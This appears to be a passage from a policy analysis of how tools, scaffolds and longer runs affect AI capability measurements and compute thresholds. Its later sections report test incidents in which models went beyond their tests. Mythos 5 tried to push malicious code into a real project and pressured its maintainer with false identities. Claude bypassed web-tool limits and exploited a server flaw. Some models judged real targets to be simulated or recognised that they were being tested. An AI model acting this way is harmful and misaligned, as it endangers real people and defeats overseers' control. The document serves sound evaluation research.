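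The table gives each model's score without tools and then with them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. The Codeforces figures are competitive programming ratings, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | Effort | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Low | 4.2 → 6.3 | 5.2 → 9.1 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| HLE | High | 10.9 → 17.3 | 14.9 → 19.0 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
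| AIME 2025 | Low | 37.1 → 57.5 | 50.4 → 72.9 | 13.3 → 15.4 |
| AIME 2025 | High | 91.7 → 98.7 | 92.5 → 97.9 | 0.8 → −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Low | 56.8 → 58.0 | 67.1 → 68.1 | 10.3 → 10.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | High | 71.5 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 80.9 | 8.6 → 6.7 |
| Codeforces | Low | 1366 → 1251 | 1595 → 1653 | 229 → 402 |
| Codeforces | High | 2230 → 2516 | 2463 → 2622 | 233 → 106 |

Tools narrowed the gap between the smaller and larger models on all four tests at high effort, but at low effort they widened it on three and barely changed it on GPQA Diamond. Terminal access even lowered the smaller model's Codeforces rating at low effort. The most likely explanation is that a small model makes more mistakes with a tool and needs a longer run to notice and fix them. If so, tools can replace some training compute, but only if the model also uses more compute at inference.

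At high effort, the smaller model with tools beat the larger one without them on HLE, AIME and Codeforces, but not on GPQA Diamond. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, such as the one in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, would cover only the larger model.

By Davidson and colleagues' shortcut, tools were therefore worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on those three tests. The AIME result is very weak evidence of that because the two models were less than a point apart without tools, so almost any improvement would have put the smaller one ahead. Scores with tools were also close to the maximum, at 98.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini. HLE is a better test because both models had plenty of room to improve, although chance could move each score by about 1.5 points.

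These scores measure what tools add to models already trained to use them. OpenAI also trained the models to work without tools, so the unaided scores are a fair baseline, but the two columns don't show how much the training with tools contributed.

*Tool-R0* (2026) suggests that practising tool calls through self-play helps small models most. Models of all sizes improved, but the smaller ones gained more points. The training brought out an ability to call tools even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. However, the tests measured how well models chose and combined tool calls, and a model can call a search engine correctly without understanding what it finds.

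### Frontier and open models in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how three models did on HLE and Chartography, both with and without tools. Chartography has 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses.

| Model | HLE, without → with tools | Chartography, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% → 65.0% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
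| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% → 63.8% | 36.6% → 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% → 63.6% | 29.6% → 83.0% |

On Chartography, software for cropping and analysing images cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 57.4% to 13.8% and Opus 5's from 70.4% to 17.0%. Both rates fell by 76%, so by that measure the tools helped the two models equally. Fable 5.1's lead shrank from 13.0 points to 3.2 because both models had fewer failures left.

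On HLE, the weaker models gained more by either measure. A stronger model may already store more of the information that a search would return. The gains are modest for all three, partly because HLE's question writers tried to avoid questions that a quick search could answer. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the test and marked an answer wrong if the model appeared to have found it on such a site.

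Tools can add even less when a model already solves nearly every problem without them. On a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of about one problem.

None of this shows what tools do for a small model. Anthropic's three models are all expensive, and without knowing their training compute, nobody can tell whether they fall above or below a proposed threshold.

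DeepSeek reports that its open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% on HLE without tools and 60.0% with them, according to *HLE With Tools*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Reference. With tools, it almost matched unaided Fable 5.1, and the gap between the two models fell from 18.2 points without tools to 5.0 when both had them. DeepSeek did not describe the tools in detail, and if it did not block sites that discuss the test, some of the 17-point gain could come from finding the answers online. The model is also not necessarily small just because it is open.

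The small models are much further behind, even with tools. Using tools and high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 17.3% on HLE in 2025, less than a third of what Fable 5.1 scored without tools a year later. Some of that difference comes from a year of better training methods.

### Using what a tool returns

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) is the most careful comparison across model sizes. Bellam gave nine open models 500 reports of problems in real software and asked them to name the pieces of code that needed changing. In the first condition, the models could not see the code. In the second, they had basic tools for searching text and reading files. The third added specialised tools, including a search engine that finds code by meaning and a map of how the pieces connect.

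| Qwen3 model | No access to the code | Basic tools | Basic and specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.9% | 8.9% | 16.6% |
| 4B | 7.1% | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| 14B | 12.4% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| 32B | 16.1% | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model started 9.0 points ahead of the 4-billion one. Basic tools nearly doubled its lead to 17.5 points, and specialised tools then cut it to 10.0. Bellam studied the second step and concluded that specialised tools help small models most. Over both steps, the larger model gained only 1.0 point more than the smaller one.

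The same thing happened on 300 newer tasks that no model could have seen in training. Basic tools added 12.1 points to the larger model's score and 1.0 to the smaller one's. A claim that tools bring small models level with large ones therefore needs a precise baseline, since "without tools" often means only that the newest tools were missing.

Bellam also tested whether tools could replace size. Over 1,250 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model with every tool scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion-parameter model with basic tools. Bellam had decided in advance to count a shortfall of less than 5 points as a match, but the shortfall could have been as large as 6 within the margin of error. It also ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 points depending on the wording of the instructions, so the study did not establish a match, but it did not rule one out for every set of instructions. If both models trained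 on the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3-8B, the larger used about eight times as much training compute.

Two further experiments help explain the pattern. Bellam gave the models placebo tools that looked identical to the specialised ones but returned random code. The placebos didn't help most models and made two of the small ones worse, so the specialised tools helped because of the information they returned. Bellam then put the right piece of code into a search result before the model began. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used it to reach a correct answer about a fifth as often as the 32-billion model did, and the 4-billion model about three fifths as often.

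Model size therefore affects the gain from a better search tool in two opposite ways. A large model gains less because it usually finds the code anyway, while a small one is more likely to overlook the answer when the tool returns it. The first effect was stronger in this study, but it may not be in tasks where every model needs the tool and the hard part is deciding what to do with the result.

Some of the small models' gain came from formatting, because the specialised tools printed the location of each piece of code in the required form and a small model could copy it. But when a model only had to name the right files, tools still raised the smallest model's score by 15.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the largest.

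A model also has to decide to use a tool. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes a test in which models were told that one of several unfamiliar tools could solve a problem, but not which one. The smallest models could not do the arithmetic themselves, so they needed a tool. A model with 9 billion parameters called no tool in 80 of 180 attempts, apparently because it tried to do the work itself. A model with 27 billion parameters was the best at solving the problems without tools, but it also tried the tools most often, with 5.6 calls per attempt. Gains from tools may therefore fall and then rise again as models grow.

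For a regulator that only wants to rank models, the main concern is that a small model with tools could overtake a large one that also has them. This rarely happens in these results. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtook the 32-billion one, but they were already within a point of each other with basic tools. In the Gemma 4 family, an 8-billion-parameter model passed a 12-billion one, but the larger model had failed to submit any answer in more than half of its attempts. Neither case shows tools moving a clearly weaker model ahead of a stronger one that was working properly.

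### Longer runs as a separate substitute

The gpt-oss results suggest that small models need longer runs as well as tools. But Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis found that scores rose more slowly as runs produced longer outputs, and stopped rising past a certain length. This pattern appeared among models from every period studied.

If each model has such a ceiling, longer runs can replace only a limited amount of training compute. But on HLE and AIME, the output length at which scores peaked grew over time, so a limit measured in 2025 could be too low for models released since.

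The evidence for a ceiling is also indirect. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best results at each output length, and those results came from different models. Scores could level off because inefficient models tend to write the longest answers, even if any one model would keep improving with longer answers. The analysis also leaves out methods that make several attempts and choose among them. Code execution could help those methods a great deal, because running a program can show which attempt works.

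Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a factor of about 25. But the underlying figures, 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens for the same GPQA Diamond score, differ by a factor of only 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

A small model also needs less compute for each token, so comparing token counts overstates how much more inference compute it uses. In compute-optimal training, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have about 1/3.2 of the parameters, so 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the inference compute. The difference in compute per token can be much smaller in practice. The smaller gpt-oss model uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and the larger one 5.1 billion, so 14.4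 times the tokens would take about 10 times the compute. Attention raises that figure, because the compute it needs grows with the length of the text.

The fewer extra tokens a model needs to make up for less training compute, the easier it is to get around a compute threshold by running the model for longer. Sometimes the increase is small. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

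The rate also depends on the task. When the two gpt-oss models were run for longer, the advantage of having more training compute multiplied in scientific programming but shrank in customer service. From this one pair, Ruiloba Portilla infers that larger models gain more on harder and longer tasks. That would reassure defenders of thresholds if dangerous tasks are hard and long.

### Finding software flaws

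Cybersecurity gives a more realistic test, because finding a flaw in a large program takes search, code execution and judgement. Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems such as Google DeepMind's Big Sleep to add more when the underlying model is better, which would make them multipliers. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. But the group's success with a strong model doesn't show whether a weaker one would have failed with the same tools.

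When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. This led several groups to test whether smaller models could do the same. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave some of the affected code to eight cheap models, most of them open. All eight, including gpt-oss-20b, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem.

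Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. Fort's company, AISLE, builds such a system, and the experiment didn't test one. The models had no tools and received only the relevant piece of code, on the assumption that a good scaffold would have found it. The LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also includes the objection that the instructions contained hints.

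A follow-up made the result look much weaker. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three of the others, including gpt-oss-20b, reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in all code will catch every real one, so the eight successes show little unless the models can also recognise safe code.

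Narrowing the search made a large difference in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models eight attempts each at the FreeBSD flaw. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding twice, and no other model did so. Given only that function, the three leading commercial models succeeded every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classes as open-source, succeeded seven times. If a tool could reliably pick out the right function, the cheaper Qwen model would be almost level on this flaw, but picking it out is most of the difficulty.

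*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. Each model had the same tools, budget and files, and was given 18 attempts.

| Model | Flaws correctly found | Candidates submitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 16 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus | 1 of 18 | 16 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 21 | $3.50 |

The models got different results with the same tools, but this is a poor test of size alone because Kimi K2 and the Claude model are much older than GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 is an open model from July 2025. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025.

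The weaker model, Kimi K2, also compares better with GPT-5.5 on cost than on score. It had no successes in 18 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. If it found a flaw in 2% of attempts, at 19 cents per attempt, each flaw would cost about $10 to find, compared with $12 for GPT-5.5. But it would also submit nearly 60 candidates for each real flaw, and someone would have to check them. Automatic checking would therefore help Kimi K2 far more than GPT-5.5.

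At least one attempt with an open model has succeeded. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a scaffold that used DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that Mythos had reported first. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. Finding that flaw therefore didn't require access to Mythos, but one known flaw isn't enough to tell how often the system would find others.

Models differ much more in their ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested six models, each with the programming framework recommended for it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, while the other four each solved fewer than 15. Those four included GLM-5.1, an open model that used the same framework as Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.4, which used the same one as GPT-5.5. The tools helped little unless the model was good enough to use them, so a regulator that tested only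 the leading models would have found most of the danger. A training-compute threshold would have picked out the same two models only if they also took more compute to train than the rest.

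## Whether tests before release can find what tools will add

Testing a leading model before release is useful only if the test shows roughly what people will later be able to do with the model. Researchers call the amount by which a test underestimates this the elicitation gap. They can measure it by improving the model's tools and prompts themselves, or by waiting to see what outsiders achieve after release. The gaps measured so far range from a few percentage points to more than twenty.

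### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering science questions with a browser. Its simplest scaffold gave the model only a command line and Python. The most elaborate added a browser, file editing and image input. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one.

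GPT-4 with the simplest scaffold solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training and 30% in the June 2023 version. METR's most elaborate scaffold raised that to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of error of 6 points, so the 8-point gain could be due to chance.

If this result is typical, a developer that tests the finished model with a simple scaffold will find most of the capability a competent outsider could get from it. A test of the model before post-training would have missed nearly all of it. But the 8 points don't measure the value of having tools, because even the simplest scaffold included a command line and Python.

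METR lists reasons to think the true gap is larger. It could train the model further only through OpenAI's own service, it left many obvious techniques untried, and few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to bring out. Its tasks also allowed only one submission, so it left out scaffolds such as LATS that need feedback on several. But METR kept some groups of tasks only if a similar agent had solved at least one of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents.

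A poor scaffold can also make a model seem less capable than it is. The same model did noticeably worse with AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, both public scaffolds, than with METR's simplest scaffold.

The AI Security Institute has published its method for elicitation experiments but not the gaps it found. Its protocol cites existing research that equates the gain from elicitation with a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. To make experiments comparable, the protocol has researchers choose a baseline in advance, run a pilot study and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

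Testers normally can't tell how much they have missed. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by using models that researchers trained to hide an ability until someone enters a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can see which techniques bring it out without the password. This is a good check on the techniques, although an ability hidden on purpose may behave differently from one nobody has noticed.

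### Scores that move with the setup

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Brand and Denain, shows how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Brand and Denain think scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If so, testers are most likely to underestimate the smaller models that a compute threshold leaves out.

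Scores vary less on tests without tools. OpenAI's open gpt-oss model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and settings. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that spread.

Some errors come from the software between the tester and the model rather than from the tester's lack of skill. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model's score on tau-bench differs by 23 points depending on which software interface the tester uses. When Brand and Denain ran gpt-oss-120b through an intermediary on Amazon's cloud service, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high. A developer testing its own model can avoid most such errors, but outsiders testing an open model often can't. Brand and Denain also found that cloud companies made more mistakes with newer models, so an outside test in the first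 weeks after release is especially likely to give too low a score.

### What Poetiq added to Gemini 3 Pro

The clearest case of outsiders improving a released model comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of them at $0.81 per puzzle. With a scaffold from the company Poetiq, the same model solved 54% at $31 per puzzle.

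Poetiq used what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which software has the model propose a solution, checks it, feeds the result back and repeats. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle.

The gain was expensive compared with running the model alone. On 100 puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro alone would cost $81 and solve 31, while the scaffold would cost $3,100 and solve 54. Each of the 23 additional solutions would cost about $131. But a developer could easily afford a few thousand dollars for a test, so the price would not have prevented it from finding the gain before release.

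Later models passed Poetiq's score without its scaffold in less than three months.

| Date of result | System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% (public puzzles) | Not reported |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's scaffold | 95.1% (public puzzles) | $8.71 |
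| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | Not reported |

The February figures come from Imbue (2026), an AI company that built its own scaffold, and the March figure comes from a summary of scores by IntuitionLabs. The comparison is not exact because ARC Prize verifies scores on hidden puzzles, while Imbue used the public set. Newer models may also have become familiar with this type of puzzle. ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

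Imbue's scaffold added 7 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, compared with the 23 that Poetiq's added to Gemini 3 Pro's. Imbue expected a smaller gain because the newer model was already close to the maximum score. But Imbue's scaffold removed 59% of its model's failures, while Poetiq's removed a third. The smaller gain in points is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve, since a test on harder puzzles might have shown a larger gain.

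Poetiq may have gained so much more than METR because ARC puzzles come with examples that software can use to check an answer. METR's agents had to submit a single answer without feedback. ARC Prize says that refinement loops can improve reliability on any task with a feedback signal, if the model knows enough about the subject. Models had also improved a great deal between the two experiments, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

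A developer should expect outside scaffolds to add more capability in hacking than in biology, and should allow a larger margin for those gains in its hacking tests. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attack on a copy of the target worked, so a scaffold can make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Someone planning laboratory work may need weeks to learn whether a step was right.

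Google could have built a similar loop, since contestants had already published the general method. But ARC Prize says such scaffolds are mostly specific to one kind of task. To rule out surprises, a developer would have to build and tune a scaffold for every dangerous task it could think of, while an outsider has to succeed with only one.

### Tests that reached real people and websites

Testers can narrow the gap by giving a model the tools it would have in use, including the open internet. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that this could cause harm during the test.

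UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks. The institute allowed internet access so that the models could download the software they needed, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

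In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. The activity began on 25 July. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran, and noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

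Poor test design contributed, because some instructions wrongly implied that the model could not solve the task within the rules. But the model also went outside the test in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task.

Open internet access also made the measurement less reliable. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A tester who estimates a success rate from 43 runs of a task assumes that no run affects another, which may not hold on the live internet.

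Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Claude also used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

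A model can get internet access during a test even when the test plan excludes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a fault in another organisation's test environment had left them online.

These incidents create a conflict for developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice. The Code expects them to test models with the tools available to misusers, which include the open internet, but a careful tester may no longer be able to give a model that access during a test.

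### What a simulated internet leaves out

How much a tester loses by simulating the internet depends on what the model would do there. If the model only needs to read, a search engine and a stored copy of many web pages may work almost as well as the live web. The copy goes out of date and omits some pages, but every model sees the same material, and the tester can remove pages that give away the answers. Brand and Denain note that testers who use the live web have to keep updating a list of blocked sites to keep the answers out.

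The loss is larger if the model would act on other people or computers. A simulation contains only the websites, programs and people its designer thought to include, so it is least likely to reveal routes that nobody foresaw. UK AISI had not foreseen that a model would use the internet to target software maintainers, so it would probably not have included any in a simulation.

Simulated people are also a poor substitute for real ones. Some benchmarks use a second model to play a customer, and Brand and Denain report that the choice of that model can change the score considerably. In a test of fraud or manipulation, a model would seem more dangerous than it is if the simulated victim were too gullible, and safer than it is if the victim were too suspicious.

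A model may also behave differently if it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), using simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, as it had in the real incident. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

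The simulation therefore reproduced the behaviour, which suggests that simulated access can reveal some serious problems. Showing that a model is safe is harder to do with a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

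Testers can allow connections only to approved sites, a middle option between a sealed simulation and the open internet. UK AISI has already used such controls in its other tests and is building them for its hacking tests. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time. An approved list works well for downloading known software, but testers can't use it to find out which unexpected website would have made a model more capable.

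Running a simulated trial first could make a later test with more access safer. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, there is about a 90% chance that it will misbehave at least once in ten simulated runs, assuming the runs are independent and the rate is the same in simulation. The trial works only if the simulation includes something for the model to attack.

### Testing again and watching leaderboards

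Repeating a test after release detects gains from tools that did not exist when the test was first run. It works best when a specific event prompts it. Under the Code of Practice's six-month rule, a new report on Gemini 3 Pro could have come well after newer models had passed Poetiq's score. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, so a tester who had examined only the earlier version would have needed to repeat the test as soon as the new one was ready.

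The new test also has to include better tools, because rerunning the original scaffold on Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 would have produced 31% again. METR has started to vary the scaffold in its own tests, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research on how different scaffolds change its time-horizon scores.

Repeated testing would also have helped with the July incident. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Each new generation of models calls for a new test of the safeguards around evaluations. The institute is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

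Watching public leaderboards would have been the fastest way to find Poetiq's gain. ARC Prize verified the score on 5 December 2025, and Poetiq published its code, so a developer or regulator could have tried the scaffold on dangerous tasks within days. The scaffold also worked with Claude Opus 4.5, so one leaderboard entry would have been a warning about at least two companies' models.

But people submit only what they want others to see. The Chinese state-sponsored group that built an attack system around Claude Code in 2025 had no reason to enter it in a contest. Leaderboards also favour affordable systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only those that cost less than $10,000 to run, so an attacker with a larger budget could have a much more capable system than any listed. Leaderboard scores also would not have predicted that Mythos 5 would try to deceive a stranger.

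Once Poetiq's score appeared, Google could still have limited how customers used Gemini, an option that the developer of an open model doesn't have.

### Forecasting later gains

Goemans and colleagues recommend forecasting how much unused capability a model has, which could give developers warning before anybody builds a new scaffold. But the cases above show that such forecasts can be far off.

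Suppose that Google had used METR's result to predict what outsiders would get from Gemini 3 Pro. METR's scaffold multiplied GPT-4's success rate by 38 ÷ 30, or about 1.27. Applying the same factor to Gemini 3 Pro gives

31% × 1.27 ≈ 39%.

Poetiq reached 54%. Basing the forecast on failures instead doesn't bring it closer to that score. METR's scaffold removed 8 of every 70 failures, and removing the same share of Gemini 3 Pro's failures also gives a forecast of about 39%. Lifland and colleagues had already called for more experiments to improve such forecasts.

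Forecasting may work better in the other direction, using what a model can do with a scaffold to predict what the next model can do without one. The AI Security Institute suggests that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to predict future capability. Poetiq's result is consistent with this, since its expensive scaffold reached a level in December that ordinary models had passed by February. A developer that finds a dangerous ability only with a very costly scaffold could assume that a later model will have it at a normal price, perhaps within months, though one set of puzzles is too little evidence to estimate how many.

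Neither kind of forecast would have predicted the July incident. Both estimate how well a model can do a task, but UK AISI was surprised by how the model behaved.

### Outside evaluators with deeper access

Outside evaluators are limited by their access to a model. METR reported that it could not train GPT-4 freely in its experiment, and it thought that full access to the parameters might have produced substantially stronger results. Evaluators inside a company could also use the company's best scaffolds and test unannounced products.

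Companies have begun to allow this. According to Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could use the same access to search for scaffolds that the company's own testers had missed.

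In the July incident, outside evaluators with unusual access found the problem. The developers trusted UK AISI to switch off the misuse filters, and in its tests UK AISI saw behaviour that it had never seen so clearly before. But switching off the filters, together with open internet access, also made it possible for the model to act against strangers. Evaluators with deeper access need better containment, and someone has to check that containment. UK AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

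Deeper access would have been less certain to catch Poetiq's gain. A few embedded evaluators might have tried a refinement loop on Gemini 3 Pro, but they would have had many other things to test. By contrast, 1,455 teams entered ARC Prize's 2025 contest. Before releasing a model generally, a developer could draw on some of that effort by giving contestants limited access and offering prizes for the best scaffold on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.
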